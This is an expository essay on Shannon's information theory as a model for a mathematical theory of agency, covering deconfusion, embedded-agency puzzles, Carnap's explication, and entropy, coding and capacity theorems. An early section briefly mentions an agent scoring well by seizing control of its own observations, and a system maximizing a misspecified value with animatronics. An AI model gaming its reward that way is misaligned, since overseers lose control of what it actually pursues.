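# Shannon's information theory as a precedent for a mathematical theory of agency

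## What deconfusion means and why Shannon is cited for it

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much information a message contains and how reliably it can travel over an imperfect line. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 with his paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". Until then, "information" had mostly been a loose everyday word. Shannon gave engineers two quantities measured in bits. Entropy measures how uncertain a receiver is about what a source will send, and capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages with as little error as one likes. He also proved theorems that connect the two.

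Some AI safety researchers hope to do something similar for other words that are also used loosely, such as "agent", "optimization" and "value". Their field is called agent foundations. When people doubt that such words have exact definitions, these researchers sometimes answer that information once looked just as unpromising. The strength of that answer depends on why Shannon's work succeeded and on whether agency resembles information in the respects that mattered.

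### Agent foundations

An agent, in this literature, is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions based on its model of the world. Researchers in the field want a mathematical account of what such systems are and how they reason, mainly to make advanced AI safe. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the field's early problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Independent researchers such as John Wentworth and small groups such as Dovetail, led by former MIRI fellow Alex Altair, now do much of the work. The field is still small. The third conference in its series, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, had room for about 35 people, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. For a broader meeting that August on alignment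 with a mathematical focus, ILIAD's announcement gave a figure of a hundred or more.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted, first of all, an exact statement of the problem that an intelligent system is supposed to solve. Their example was a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Soares and Fallenstein called this the type of formalization they were looking for, but found it inadequate because reward in the Legg–Hutter measure depends on what the agent observes, so an agent can score well by seizing control of its own observations.

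Suppose the score instead depends on the amount of diamond in the world, with diamond defined by its arrangement of carbon atoms. Even for a goal this simple, someone must specify how to identify carbon atoms in whatever model of the world the agent has built, and how to keep identifying them after the agent learns that atoms are made of something else. Human values are even harder to specify. If programmers train a system on scenes of happy people labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits the scenes may favour human-shaped things that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein imagined such a system making many cheerful animatronics.

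In the textbook definition, optimizing means using a function that gives each action a score to pick the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, grants that this definition suits a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and knows what each button does. But an agent that is part of the world it acts on has no such function available, because its own choice is a fact about that world. The survey gives the example of an agent that must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it can't calculate the expected value of taking the ten in the usual way, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero.

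An agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions may do no better. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and let the agent take the five as soon as it finds a proof of P. A proof of P would then make P true. The first half would hold because the agent would take the five and get five dollars. The second half would hold because the agent would not take the ten, and logic counts a conditional with a false "if" clause as true. So the agent can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with that property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof of P and takes the five.

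Every step of the reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is absurd. The problem is the phrase "what would happen if I took the ten", for which Demski and Garrabrant had no satisfactory definition when the chooser is part of the world it reasons about. They wrote that nobody could yet say what optimization by such agents is "even in theory without making major type errors", that is, without treating one kind of mathematical object as another.

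### Deconfusion

Researchers in the field use the word "deconfusion" for getting out of this kind of trouble. In a research update for MIRI, Nate Soares (2018) explained it as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The update also quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that without the concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

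Infinity is the first illustration. At ten, Soares was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, Soares had no such puzzles, having learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in the nineteenth century. On Cantor's account, two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly, and a list of all the whole numbers with eight extra items at the front still pairs off with the whole numbers. Subtraction has no single answer for infinite sizes, so subtracting infinity from both sides is not legitimate. Soares concludes that a student of twenty need not be as good a mathematician as Cantor to think coherently about infinity, because somebody who has become less confused can pass the result on.

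Soares gives two similar cases from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects through an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and, according to Soares, condensed those pages into three lines. Maxwell's 1865 paper actually had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside later reduced to the four in modern textbooks. Archimedes did useful work in integral and differential calculus about two thousand years before teachers could pass calculus on to pupils. In a footnote, Soares adds Lagrange and Hamilton's reworking of Newton's mechanics, Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the formal foundations of mathematics.

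Shannon does not appear on the list or anywhere else in the post. This is a little surprising, since his 1948 theory would have been at least as good an example as Cauchy's work. It may also matter that Faraday's experiments and Archimedes' work on areas and volumes had produced many correct results before anyone formalized them. The list also includes only successes, so it shows that formalization can transform a subject but not how often attempts have failed.

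In the same post, Soares wrote that most people at MIRI did not expect solutions to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. The post gives a modest example of success. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but by 2018 there was one, called logical induction. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had no use for it, but valued it because it left its inventors somewhat less confused. Soares also admitted needing care to avoid talking nonsense about "optimization" and "aiming".

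Deconfusion need not involve mathematics. Another of Soares's examples is conversation about the risks of AI. By his account, such conversations tended to go round in circles in 1998 ("we could just unplug it") but improved as people sorted out their ideas, until a teenager could avoid the confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book written in prose. *Deconfusion*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, gives the word both a narrow sense, the branch of alignment research in the 2018 update, and a broad sense that applies to any subject.

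Researchers in agent foundations want to go further than good prose. Dovetail's page *Deconfusion* reports strong intuitions among researchers that certain formal objects should be definable, but says the work "hasn't succeeded yet". The field also has no agreed test of success. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes a field without a shared set of concepts, theories or methods, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* states the task as finding definitions that people come to generally agree on. Agreement is a weak test, since a small group of like-minded people can agree on a bad definition. This is one reason to want a precedent from outside the field.

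### Where Shannon comes in

The best-known appeal to information theory uses a quantity from Shannon's theory but does not name him. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) uses the term True Name for a mathematical definition that holds up however hard somebody tries to exploit it. Wentworth's example is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Wentworth wanted definitions of the same quality for optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals. Readers have taken up the example in forum comments, and one remarked that mutual information was of no use until somebody had formulated information, and that a definition of morality must likewise wait for definitions of agency and of doing.

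Dovetail's wiki cites Shannon for a different purpose. *How theory can help AI safety* credits him with showing that any medium of communication comes down to a "bit rate", so nobody needs to build separate lines for text, audio and video. It also cites Alan Turing, who showed that one machine could carry out any computation, and Einstein's E = mc², which showed that matter held enormous energy long before anyone could extract it. The page uses all three to show that theory can turn engineers towards or away from a whole category of projects. A mathematical description of a corrigible AI, one that does not resist correction, might do the same. The page adds that none of these examples gave engineers numbers to calculate with, which understates Shannon's result, because his capacity formula gives a number for a particular line. Altair writes in *About this wiki* that the wiki is meant to show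 where Dovetail stands, not to persuade, so it would be unfair to treat a few sentences in it as a worked-out argument.

The boldest use of the precedent is *A Mathematical Theory of Value* by Cheng Qian (2026), who is outside this circle. The paper sets out to apply "the method of Shannon (1948)" to value. Qian sets aside morality, price and psychology, and defines value as the rate at which an agent converts a physical resource into progress towards its goal. An axiom of scale invariance then leads to a Cauchy functional equation, which can describe, for instance, functions that turn products into sums. Logarithms are the only well-behaved functions that do this, and Qian's measure of value is a weighted sum of logarithms. The derivation looks like Shannon's, but the mathematics can fix the formula only after somebody has decided what the formula is about. The uniqueness of the logarithm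 will not persuade a reader who thinks that morality and psychology were most of what "value" meant.

These citations are real but occasional, and MIRI's own early writing preferred other precedents. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, named Turing and Alonzo Church for the theory of computation, and Andrey Kolmogorov for probability, which the essay called a "particularly good analogy". For centuries people who tried to formalize uncertainty had reasoned themselves into paradoxes, and Kolmogorov's axioms put an end to that. (They did not put an end to the argument over whether a probability is a frequency or a degree of belief, which continues.)

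The essay and the 2014 agenda both cite Shannon, but for a different paper, on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a man inside, because each step of a calculating machine necessarily follows from the one before, while no move in chess does. There was a man inside, but in 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfect chess. It would search the tree of every possible continuation and work back from the final positions to the best move. No computer can finish that search. Deep Blue used many shortcuts to beat the world champion in 1997, but programmers had known since 1950 what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to provide foundations for general intelligence "in the same sense" as Shannon had for computer chess.

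MIRI concluded that someone who can't write a program for a task, even for an arbitrarily large computer, is probably missing a concept. The essay's test case is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond, which nobody knew how to do.

This rule is sensible, but Shannon's 1948 information theory is a closer precedent for a theory of agency. The rules of chess already define checkmate, and Shannon supplied a procedure for reaching it. No rules defined information, so he had to decide what to measure before he could prove anything about it. Anyone who wants to define agency or values is in the same position.

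### Carnap's explication

Philosophers have an older account of this activity. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), called it explication: the replacement of a vague concept in everyday or early scientific use by an exact one. (The subject of the book is the same concept that MIRI was to choose as its favourite analogy.) Carnap asked four things of the replacement:

1. Similarity. In most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one, though considerable differences are allowable.
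2. Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. It helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
4. Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept and accepted that it was less similar to the old one, because they could make many more true generalizations about the animals that remained. Another example is temperature, which began as a refinement of "warm" and "warmer", and people came to trust the thermometer over their skin. Carnap did not think that an explication could be strictly right or wrong. Because the original concept is vague, there is no exact fact for the replacement to match, and one can only ask whether it is satisfactory, or better than its rivals.

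Carnap's requirements are a more specific guide to a good definition of agency than general agreement is. They also reveal a difficulty that talk of deconfusion can hide. Zoologists lost nothing important when they stopped counting whales as fish. But if a powerful AI pursues a definition of human values that omits something people care about, people lose that thing. Researchers in agent foundations may therefore need definitions that match ordinary use much more closely than Carnap required, and it is not obvious that such concepts can also be exact and fruitful.

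Shannon gave information an exact definition, and few concepts of the last century have been as fruitful. Which features of his case explain that success, and do agency, optimization and values share them?

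## What Shannon's 1948 theory made precise

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) starts from a task that engineers already faced every day, which is to reproduce at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. The message is selected from a set of possible messages. A telegraph company does not know in advance which telegram a customer will bring, so its equipment must be able to handle all of them. The task therefore depends on how many possible messages there are and how likely each one is, but not on what they mean, so Shannon left meaning out.

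In 1928, Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon agreed for practical reasons. Adding a two-position relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states and adds one to the base-2 logarithm. A logarithmic measure also gives two punched cards twice the capacity of one, as one would expect. Shannon called the base-2 unit a bit, a word J. W. Tukey had suggested. Hartley's measure suits equally likely messages that arrive intact, but Shannon also wanted to allow for unequal probabilities and noise.

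### The parts of a communication system

Shannon divided every communication system into five parts. A source produces the message, such as the letters of a telegram. An encoder (Shannon's word was "transmitter") turns the message into a signal, such as a sequence of dots and dashes. The channel, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light, carries the signal, and noise may alter it on the way. A decoder (Shannon's "receiver") reconstructs the message from whatever arrives, and the destination is the person or thing the message is for. Engineers design the encoder and decoder but usually can't change the other parts. Shannon could therefore ask a definite question: how well can the best possible encoder and decoder do for a given source and channel?

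To answer it, he needed mathematical stand-ins for the source and the channel, and he used probabilities for both. This is natural for noise but less so for English writing, since people don't choose their words at random. Shannon defended the idealization with an experiment, which *Shannon, Orwell, and the Thinking Machine* (Sarkar, 2026) reconstructs. He opened a book at random and copied a word. He then opened the book somewhere else, read until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. He repeated the procedure with each new word. The method uses only how often one word follows another, but the resulting text contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would represent such a source well enough.

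### Entropy

Suppose a source emits letters, and each letter has a known probability p. Entropy is the average of log2(1/p) over the letters, or

H = −Σ p log2 p,

measured in bits per letter. If one letter is certain, H is zero. If there are n letters and all are equally likely, H takes its greatest possible value, log2 n, which is Hartley's measure.

Shannon's own example has four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each choice is independent of the ones before. The logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so

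H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Four letters can be written in binary with two digits each. Shannon's code uses fewer digits on average by giving the more common letters shorter codewords: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the code needs no spaces between letters, and the string 1001110 can only mean BADA. Half the letters take one digit, a quarter take two and a quarter take three, so the average is 1.75 digits per letter, exactly equal to the entropy.

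Polyanskiy and Wu's graduate textbook *Information Theory* (2023) presents the same source as a game of Twenty Questions. Asking "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?" takes 1.75 questions on average, the fewest possible, while starting with "Is it A or B?" always takes two. Each question in the best strategy splits the remaining probability in half, which is possible only because the probabilities in this example are powers of one half. For other probabilities, the best average lies between H and H + 1. An encoder can keep the excess small per letter by encoding many letters together as one block, because the excess is then at most one digit for the whole block.

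Real sources also have patterns that run from letter to letter. In English, H often follows T, and hardly anything except U follows Q. Shannon defined the entropy of such a source as the average uncertainty about the next letter given the letters before it. Counting patterns up to about eight letters long, he estimated that English has roughly half the entropy it would have if writers could choose letters freely. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and ask someone to restore them. If a reader can restore a text that has lost half its letters, at least half of what people write follows from the structure of the language.

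### Typical sequences and the source coding theorem

In a short message from the four-letter source almost anything can happen. In a long message of n letters, about half the letters will be A, about a quarter B, and about an eighth each C and D. The probability of any particular message with these proportions is

(1/2)^(n/2) × (1/4)^(n/4) × (1/8)^(n/8) × (1/8)^(n/8) = 2^(−1.75n).

When n is large, nearly every message of n symbols that a source with entropy H produces has a probability of about 2^(−nH). Information theorists call these messages typical sequences. Their probabilities add up to nearly one, so there must be about 2^(nH) of them.

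With n = 10,000 there are 4^10,000, or 2^20,000, possible messages, of which only about 2^17,500 are typical. The typical messages are a tiny fraction of the total but together have almost all the probability. The exponent 17,500 is accurate only to within a small percentage, so the count itself could be off by a factor of a large power of two. Shannon's precise claim concerns the exponent per letter. For any positive tolerance, once n is large enough, (1/n) log2(1/p) is within that tolerance of H for every sequence, where p is the sequence's probability, except for a set of sequences whose total probability is also below the tolerance.

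The most probable message, a string of 10,000 As, is not a typical one. Its probability, 2^(−10,000), is far greater than that of any one typical message, but there is only one such string, so we should not expect to see it.

The source coding theorem now follows by counting. The encoder gives each typical sequence its own label. There are about 2^(nH) such sequences, so each label needs slightly more than nH binary digits, or slightly more than H per letter. The encoder gives the other sequences longer labels, preceded by a signal that tells the decoder to expect one. These sequences are so rare that they hardly change the average number of digits per letter.

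A code needs at least H binary digits per letter. At 1.7 digits per letter, a message of 10,000 letters gets a label of 17,000 digits. There are only 2^17,000 such labels for about 2^17,500 typical messages, so nearly all the typical messages would have to share a label. Accepting some failures does not help. Shannon proved that the number of n-letter sequences needed to cover any fixed fraction of the probability, whether 99 per cent or one per cent, grows as 2^(nH). Even a code that loses half of all messages therefore needs almost H digits per letter when the messages are long.

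### Mutual information and capacity

So far every digit has arrived as the encoder sent it. Suppose instead that a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and that noise flips one digit in a hundred. The line transmits fewer than 990 bits of information a second, even though about 990 digits a second arrive correctly. To show why the errors can't simply be subtracted, Shannon considered a line so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input. Half the digits would still be right by chance, so subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

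Subtracting only the number of wrong digits overstates how much information a line conveys, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon instead subtracted the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. He called this conditional entropy the equivocation, and textbooks write it H(X|Y), with X for the input and Y for the output. On a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second with one error in a hundred, the equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, so the line conveys 919 bits a second. If each digit is as likely to be wrong as right, the equivocation is one bit per digit, and the line conveys nothing.

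The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The information transmitted, H(X) − H(X|Y), is symmetrical: the output reduces uncertainty about the input by exactly as much as the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Shannon justified subtracting H(X|Y), the equivocation, by imagining an observer who sees both ends of the line and sends corrections to the receiver over a second, noiseless line. The observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the second line can carry H(X|Y) bits for each digit on the first, but not if it can carry less. The equivocation is therefore the amount of information missing at the receiver, and one could test this with a second line.

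Mutual information depends on how people use the channel as well as on the channel itself. Somebody who only ever sends zeros conveys nothing, however good the line. Shannon therefore defined the capacity of a channel as the greatest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

C = max I(X;Y).

Shannon gave an example of a code that reaches capacity exactly. Digits travel in blocks of seven, and in each block either nothing goes wrong or exactly one digit flips. These eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which one occurred takes three bits, which leaves at most four of the seven digits for the message, so the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit. Richard Hamming had found a code that achieves this rate. Four digits carry the message, and the encoder sets the other three so that three overlapping groups of digits each contain an even number of ones.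 The decoder checks whether each group still has an even number of ones. The pattern of odd and even results, read as a binary number, gives the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there isn't one.

### A channel that flips 11 per cent of its digits

Most channels are less tidy. Take one that flips each digit independently with probability 0.11. Whatever the input, the uncertainty about the output is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.11 and 0.89:

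−0.11 log2 0.11 − 0.89 log2 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 bits.

The output is one binary digit, so its entropy is at most one bit, which it reaches when the sender uses zeros and ones equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.5, or about half a bit per use.

What would this mean for somebody who has to use the channel? The natural defence against noise is repetition. The sender transmits each digit three times and the decoder takes a majority vote, which fails only when noise flips at least two of the three. The chance of that is 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4 per cent. The physicist David MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives the general formula, which produces these figures for the present channel:

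| Times each digit is sent | Message bits per use | Errors after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.1% |

Repeating each digit more times makes errors rarer, but the transmission rate falls towards zero. MacKay gives the example of a disk drive that misreads one digit in ten. To bring errors down to one in 10^15, roughly the level a customer would expect, the maker would need about sixty copies of every digit, and so about sixty drives in place of one.

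Shannon proved that the error rate can shrink towards zero without the rate of communication doing the same. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, almost everybody before 1948 thought the two had to shrink together, and Shannon acknowledged that one would expect this. On the 0.11 channel, engineers can send at any rate below half a bit per use, say 0.49, and make the probability of error as small as they like at that rate by encoding longer and longer stretches of the message at once.

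MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding*, a set of lecture notes, shows how much a better code can gain when the sender may use this channel 1,000 times and wants the whole message to arrive intact with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. If the sender transmits 1,000 bits without any protection, about 110 of them will flip. Repetition requires 21 copies of each bit, so only 47 bits get across. A Reed–Muller code, an algebraic scheme that turns seven message bits into 64 digits so that any two codewords differ in at least 32 places, gets 112 bits across in 1,024 uses. The best possible code would get between 414 and 416 bits across in 1,000 uses. Calculating from capacity gives 500 bits, about 20 per cent too many, because codes approach capacity only as they get longer.

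### The random-coding proof

Shannon proved the theorem by calculating how well a code chosen at random would perform. He had constructed good codes only for a few special cases.

Suppose the sender wants a rate of 0.4 on the 0.11 channel and uses the channel n times for each message. This requires 2^(0.4n) codewords, each a string of n binary digits. Coin tosses determine every digit of every codeword, and both sender and receiver have the full list. The sender transmits one codeword, and the channel flips about 11 per cent of its digits.

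The decoder looks for codewords that could plausibly have produced the received string, which are those that differ from it in about 11 per cent of places. The pattern of flips is like a message from a source with probabilities 0.11 and 0.89, which has an entropy of half a bit per digit. There are therefore about 2^(0.5n) typical patterns of flips, and as many strings, whether codewords or not, that differ from the received string by such a pattern. When n is large, the true codeword is almost certainly one of these strings, and the decoder goes wrong only if another codeword is also among them.

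There are 2^n strings, so a codeword picked at random falls among the candidates with probability about 2^(0.5n) / 2^n = 2^(−0.5n). The list contains about 2^(0.4n) other codewords, so the chance that any of them falls among the candidates is at most about 2^(0.4n) × 2^(−0.5n) = 2^(−0.1n). For n = 10,000 this is 2^(−1,000), which is effectively zero. The same calculation works for any rate below 0.5, though at a rate of 0.49 the codewords must be much longer to make the error probability small.

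This figure is an average over all the codes that the coin might have produced. At least one code must have an error no larger than the average, so a tiny average is enough to prove the theorem. Shannon pointed out that it also implies that nearly all the codes must be nearly as good as the best.

Shannon's proof shows that almost every code is good but doesn't identify a usable one. He admitted that it had some of the deficiencies of a pure existence proof, and that following its method in practice was generally out of the question. At n = 10,000 and a rate of 0.4, the list of codewords has 2^4,000 entries, too many to store or search. Engineers took decades to find practical codes that come close to capacity. Even a more modest code has far more codewords than anyone will use. Polyanskiy and Wu imagine a sender who transmits one codeword a second for the lifetime of the universe, about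 10^18 seconds, and uses at most 2^60 codewords out of a list of 2^400. The list must still include the rest, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones the sender will need. This follows from Shannon's first step, which treats a message as a selection from a set of possibilities.

### The converse, and why matching bounds matter

Random codes fail at rates above half a bit per use. At a rate of 0.6, there are about 2^(0.1n) false candidates for every true one. This doesn't show that a cleverer code would fail too. Shannon needed a second proof for that, called the converse, which has to cover every possible code.

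The short version in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes starts with a choice among M equally likely messages, which amounts to log2 M bits, and a decoder that is wrong with probability e.

1. The decoder has nothing to work with except the channel's output, and no amount of processing can add information about the message. So the decoded message and the original share at most nC bits, the most that n uses of the channel can convey.
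2. If the decoder is seldom wrong, little uncertainty about the original can remain once one has seen the decoded message. One bit is enough to settle whether the decoder was wrong, and in the fraction e of cases where it was, another log2 M bits will certainly settle what the message was. So at most 1 + e log2 M bits of uncertainty remain.
3. The original log2 M bits are the sum of what the two messages share and what remains uncertain. So log2 M is at most nC + 1 + e log2 M.

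If the rate is R, then log2 M is nR, and rearranging gives

e ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR).

On the 0.11 channel at a rate of 0.6, the right-hand side approaches 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 1/6, so at least about one message in six will be decoded incorrectly, no matter how long or well designed the code is.

Shannon also stated that the limiting rate is the same for any accepted probability of error strictly between zero and one. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) sets out the modern form of this result beside its counterpart for compression. With the error probability fixed, the best compression tends to H bits per letter as messages get longer, and the best transmission rate tends to C bits per use. The proofs draw on Shannon's theorems and on stronger converses. At a rate above capacity, the probability of error therefore approaches one as the code gets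 longer.

Each theorem consists of a pair of matching bounds. One proof shows that engineers can reach a certain rate, or come as close to it as they like, and the other shows that no method can exceed it. Either proof alone would leave other values possible. If Shannon had proved only that rates below half a bit are achievable on the 0.11 channel, the true limit might have been 0.7 or, plausibly, 0.89, the share of digits that arrive intact. If he had proved only that higher rates are impossible, the limit might have been zero, as most engineers supposed. Together the proofs determine a single value, so any correct formula for the greatest reliable rate must give that value.

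Capacity is defined as the maximum of a difference between entropies. The greatest rate at which encoders and decoders can communicate reliably is defined independently, in terms of codes and errors. Polyanskiy and Wu call these "information" capacity and "operational" capacity, and treat them as separate until they prove them equal for channels like this one. Such a proof is a stronger reason to accept a definition than its elegance or its agreement with intuition.

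However, the bounds single out this quantity only when the goal is to make errors as rare as one likes. If an engineer insists on no errors at all, the maximum rate on the 0.11 channel falls from half a bit to zero, because noise can turn any string into any other, however rarely. Some other channels still have a positive maximum rate, but Polyanskiy and Wu write that finding it is often a hard combinatorial problem. Shannon's formula is simple partly because he allowed errors that could be made arbitrarily rare.

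### Axioms and implications

Shannon also offered a different sort of argument for entropy. He listed three properties that one might reasonably require of any measure of uncertainty:

1. It should change continuously as the probabilities change.
2. When all the outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number.
3. If one choice is broken into two successive choices, the original uncertainty should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. For example, a choice among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is the same as a toss of a fair coin followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

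Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p has all three properties, where K is a positive constant that fixes the unit. He wrote that the theorem and its assumptions "are in no way necessary for the present theory", and that he included them chiefly to make his later definitions plausible. He expected the "real justification of these definitions" to "reside in their implications".

Shannon was right to emphasize that, because axioms of this kind are easy to vary. Polyanskiy and Wu list six other conditions that also lead to entropy alone. They then point out that a family of measures due to Alfréd Rényi satisfies all of them except subadditivity, the requirement that the uncertainty of two things together never exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties. One member of the family, −log2 Σ p², gives about 1.54 bits for the four-letter source, whose entropy is 1.75 bits.

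For compression, the source coding theorem justifies using Shannon's entropy as the measure of uncertainty without having to argue from axioms that subadditivity is indispensable, which an opponent could deny. No code can bring the four-letter source down to an average of 1.54 digits per letter without losing messages, but one code brings it down to 1.75. The theorem settles how far messages can be compressed, a question people could ask without having heard of entropy. Rényi's measures have uses elsewhere, for instance in cryptography, and Polyanskiy and Wu think that information theory needs other measures besides Shannon's once it leaves its classical problems.

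In Carnap's terms, the axioms are a reason to think entropy is similar to the everyday notion of uncertainty, while the coding theorems show that entropy is fruitful. Shannon relied on the coding theorems and said he could do without the axioms, which matters for anyone who takes him as a model for a new measure. Qian's derivation of a measure of value resembles the axiomatic part of the 1948 paper.

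### One stream of bits for every kind of message

The encoder should remove redundancy from the message, to avoid wasting the channel, and add redundancy that lets the decoder correct errors. One might expect the best results from a single design that does both and is tailored to the particular source and noise, with one scheme for speech over copper wire and another for pictures over radio.

Shannon's theorems imply that such a combined design gains nothing in the long run. A source's messages can cross a channel with as little error as one likes if the source produces fewer bits per second than the channel's capacity, but not if it produces more. An engineer can reach this limit in two separate stages, first compressing the source into bits without considering the channel, then protecting those bits against noise without considering the source. The four-letter source needs 1.75 bits per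 letter and the 0.11 channel carries about half a bit per use, so each letter takes about three and a half uses of the channel. No combined scheme can do better on long messages.

Dovetail's wiki cites Shannon for this result. Whatever the messages are, the designers of a line need to know only how many bits per second it must carry. Polyanskiy and Wu credit the separation with establishing bits as the "universal currency" of the digital age. Sarkar observes that people who measure a photograph in megabytes and an internet connection in megabits per second tacitly accept Shannon's view that one can treat communication as a digital process.

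Sound and pictures need further theory because they vary continuously. Shannon showed that a channel with a bandwidth of W cycles per second, a signal of average power P and random ("white") noise of power N has a capacity of W log2(1 + P/N) bits per second. With a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second and a signal with a thousand times the power of the noise, the capacity is about 30,000 bits per second.

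The source is harder to treat, because recording the exact pressure of a sound wave at even one instant would take infinitely many digits, so no channel with finite capacity can carry speech perfectly. But listeners don't need perfection, so Shannon let the engineer specify a function that measures the error when the source sends one signal and the receiver gets another, and the average error that users will tolerate. He then defined the rate of the source as the smallest mutual information between original and copy that keeps the average error within that limit. He proved that a channel whose capacity is at least this rate can deliver the required quality, or come as near to it as one likes, and that a channel with less capacity can't. For a white noise source, with squared error as the measure, each halving of the permitted error adds W bits per second.

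When compression and error correction are separate stages, they reach their limits only with long blocks, which cause delay because the encoder must wait for the whole block before it can begin. With short messages or simple equipment, an arrangement without this separation may be better. Shannon's example was the ordinary telegraph, which sent English without first compressing it. This wasted about half the time on the line, but it let a clerk correct many wrong letters from the context.

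The theory also needs a measure of quality from outside itself. For speech, Shannon suggested counting the words that listeners misunderstand. He could not write down this function because it depends on the structure of the ear and brain, but he thought that enough hearing experiments could in principle determine it. Once someone supplies the function, the theory gives the number of bits needed for a given quality.

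## How the theory came about and why it succeeded

In February 1939 Shannon, a 22-year-old graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to his mentor Vannevar Bush that he had been working "off and on" on the fundamental properties of systems for transmitting "intelligence", the engineers' word for whatever telephones, telegraphs, radio and television carried. He published the theory in 1948. *The Essential Message* (Guizzo, 2003) reconstructs the years between from letters and interviews and finds no moment of sudden insight. Shannon himself jokingly denied having had a "eureka moment". This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to develop a mathematical theory of another concept, such as agency, because they can look for favourable circumstances instead of waiting for a flash of genius.

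### Telegraphs and telephones

Telegraph engineers compressed English long before anyone had a theory of compression. Morse code gives the letter E a single dot and the rarer X four symbols. In 1924 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T, asked what limits the speed of a telegraph line, and considered both the shape of the electrical pulses and the choice of code. By 1928 he had a definite limit. As Monoskop's bibliography *Information theory* summarizes it, a line can carry at most twice as many independent pulses a second as its bandwidth in cycles per second, so a line with a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second can carry at most 6,000 pulses a second.

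A pulse can have many possible heights, however, so limiting the number of pulses does not by itself limit the information they carry. In 1928 Hartley used a logarithm to measure how much a choice among heights, or among letters, can convey. He first had to decide which messages should count. He imagined telegraph operators who speak different languages, so that one operator's message is gibberish to another. He then replaced the operator with a ball that opens and closes the contacts by rolling at random into pockets. The line must carry the ball's message as faithfully as a person's, so Hartley concluded that engineers should ignore what he called "psychological factors". He thus left meaning out of the theory twenty years before Shannon, who is famous for doing so.

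In 1982 Shannon told Robert Price, an engineer who was asking him about the theory's origins, that "the real thing for me was Hartley's paper". Shannon's colleague John Pierce had given a different account in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), writing that he and Shannon both thought Nyquist's work more fruitful and that Hartley's measure had not cleared up many hard problems. *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (Rioul and Magossi, 2014) quotes a 1984 remark in which Shannon said that Hartley had left the best encoding, noise and probabilities for others to deal with.

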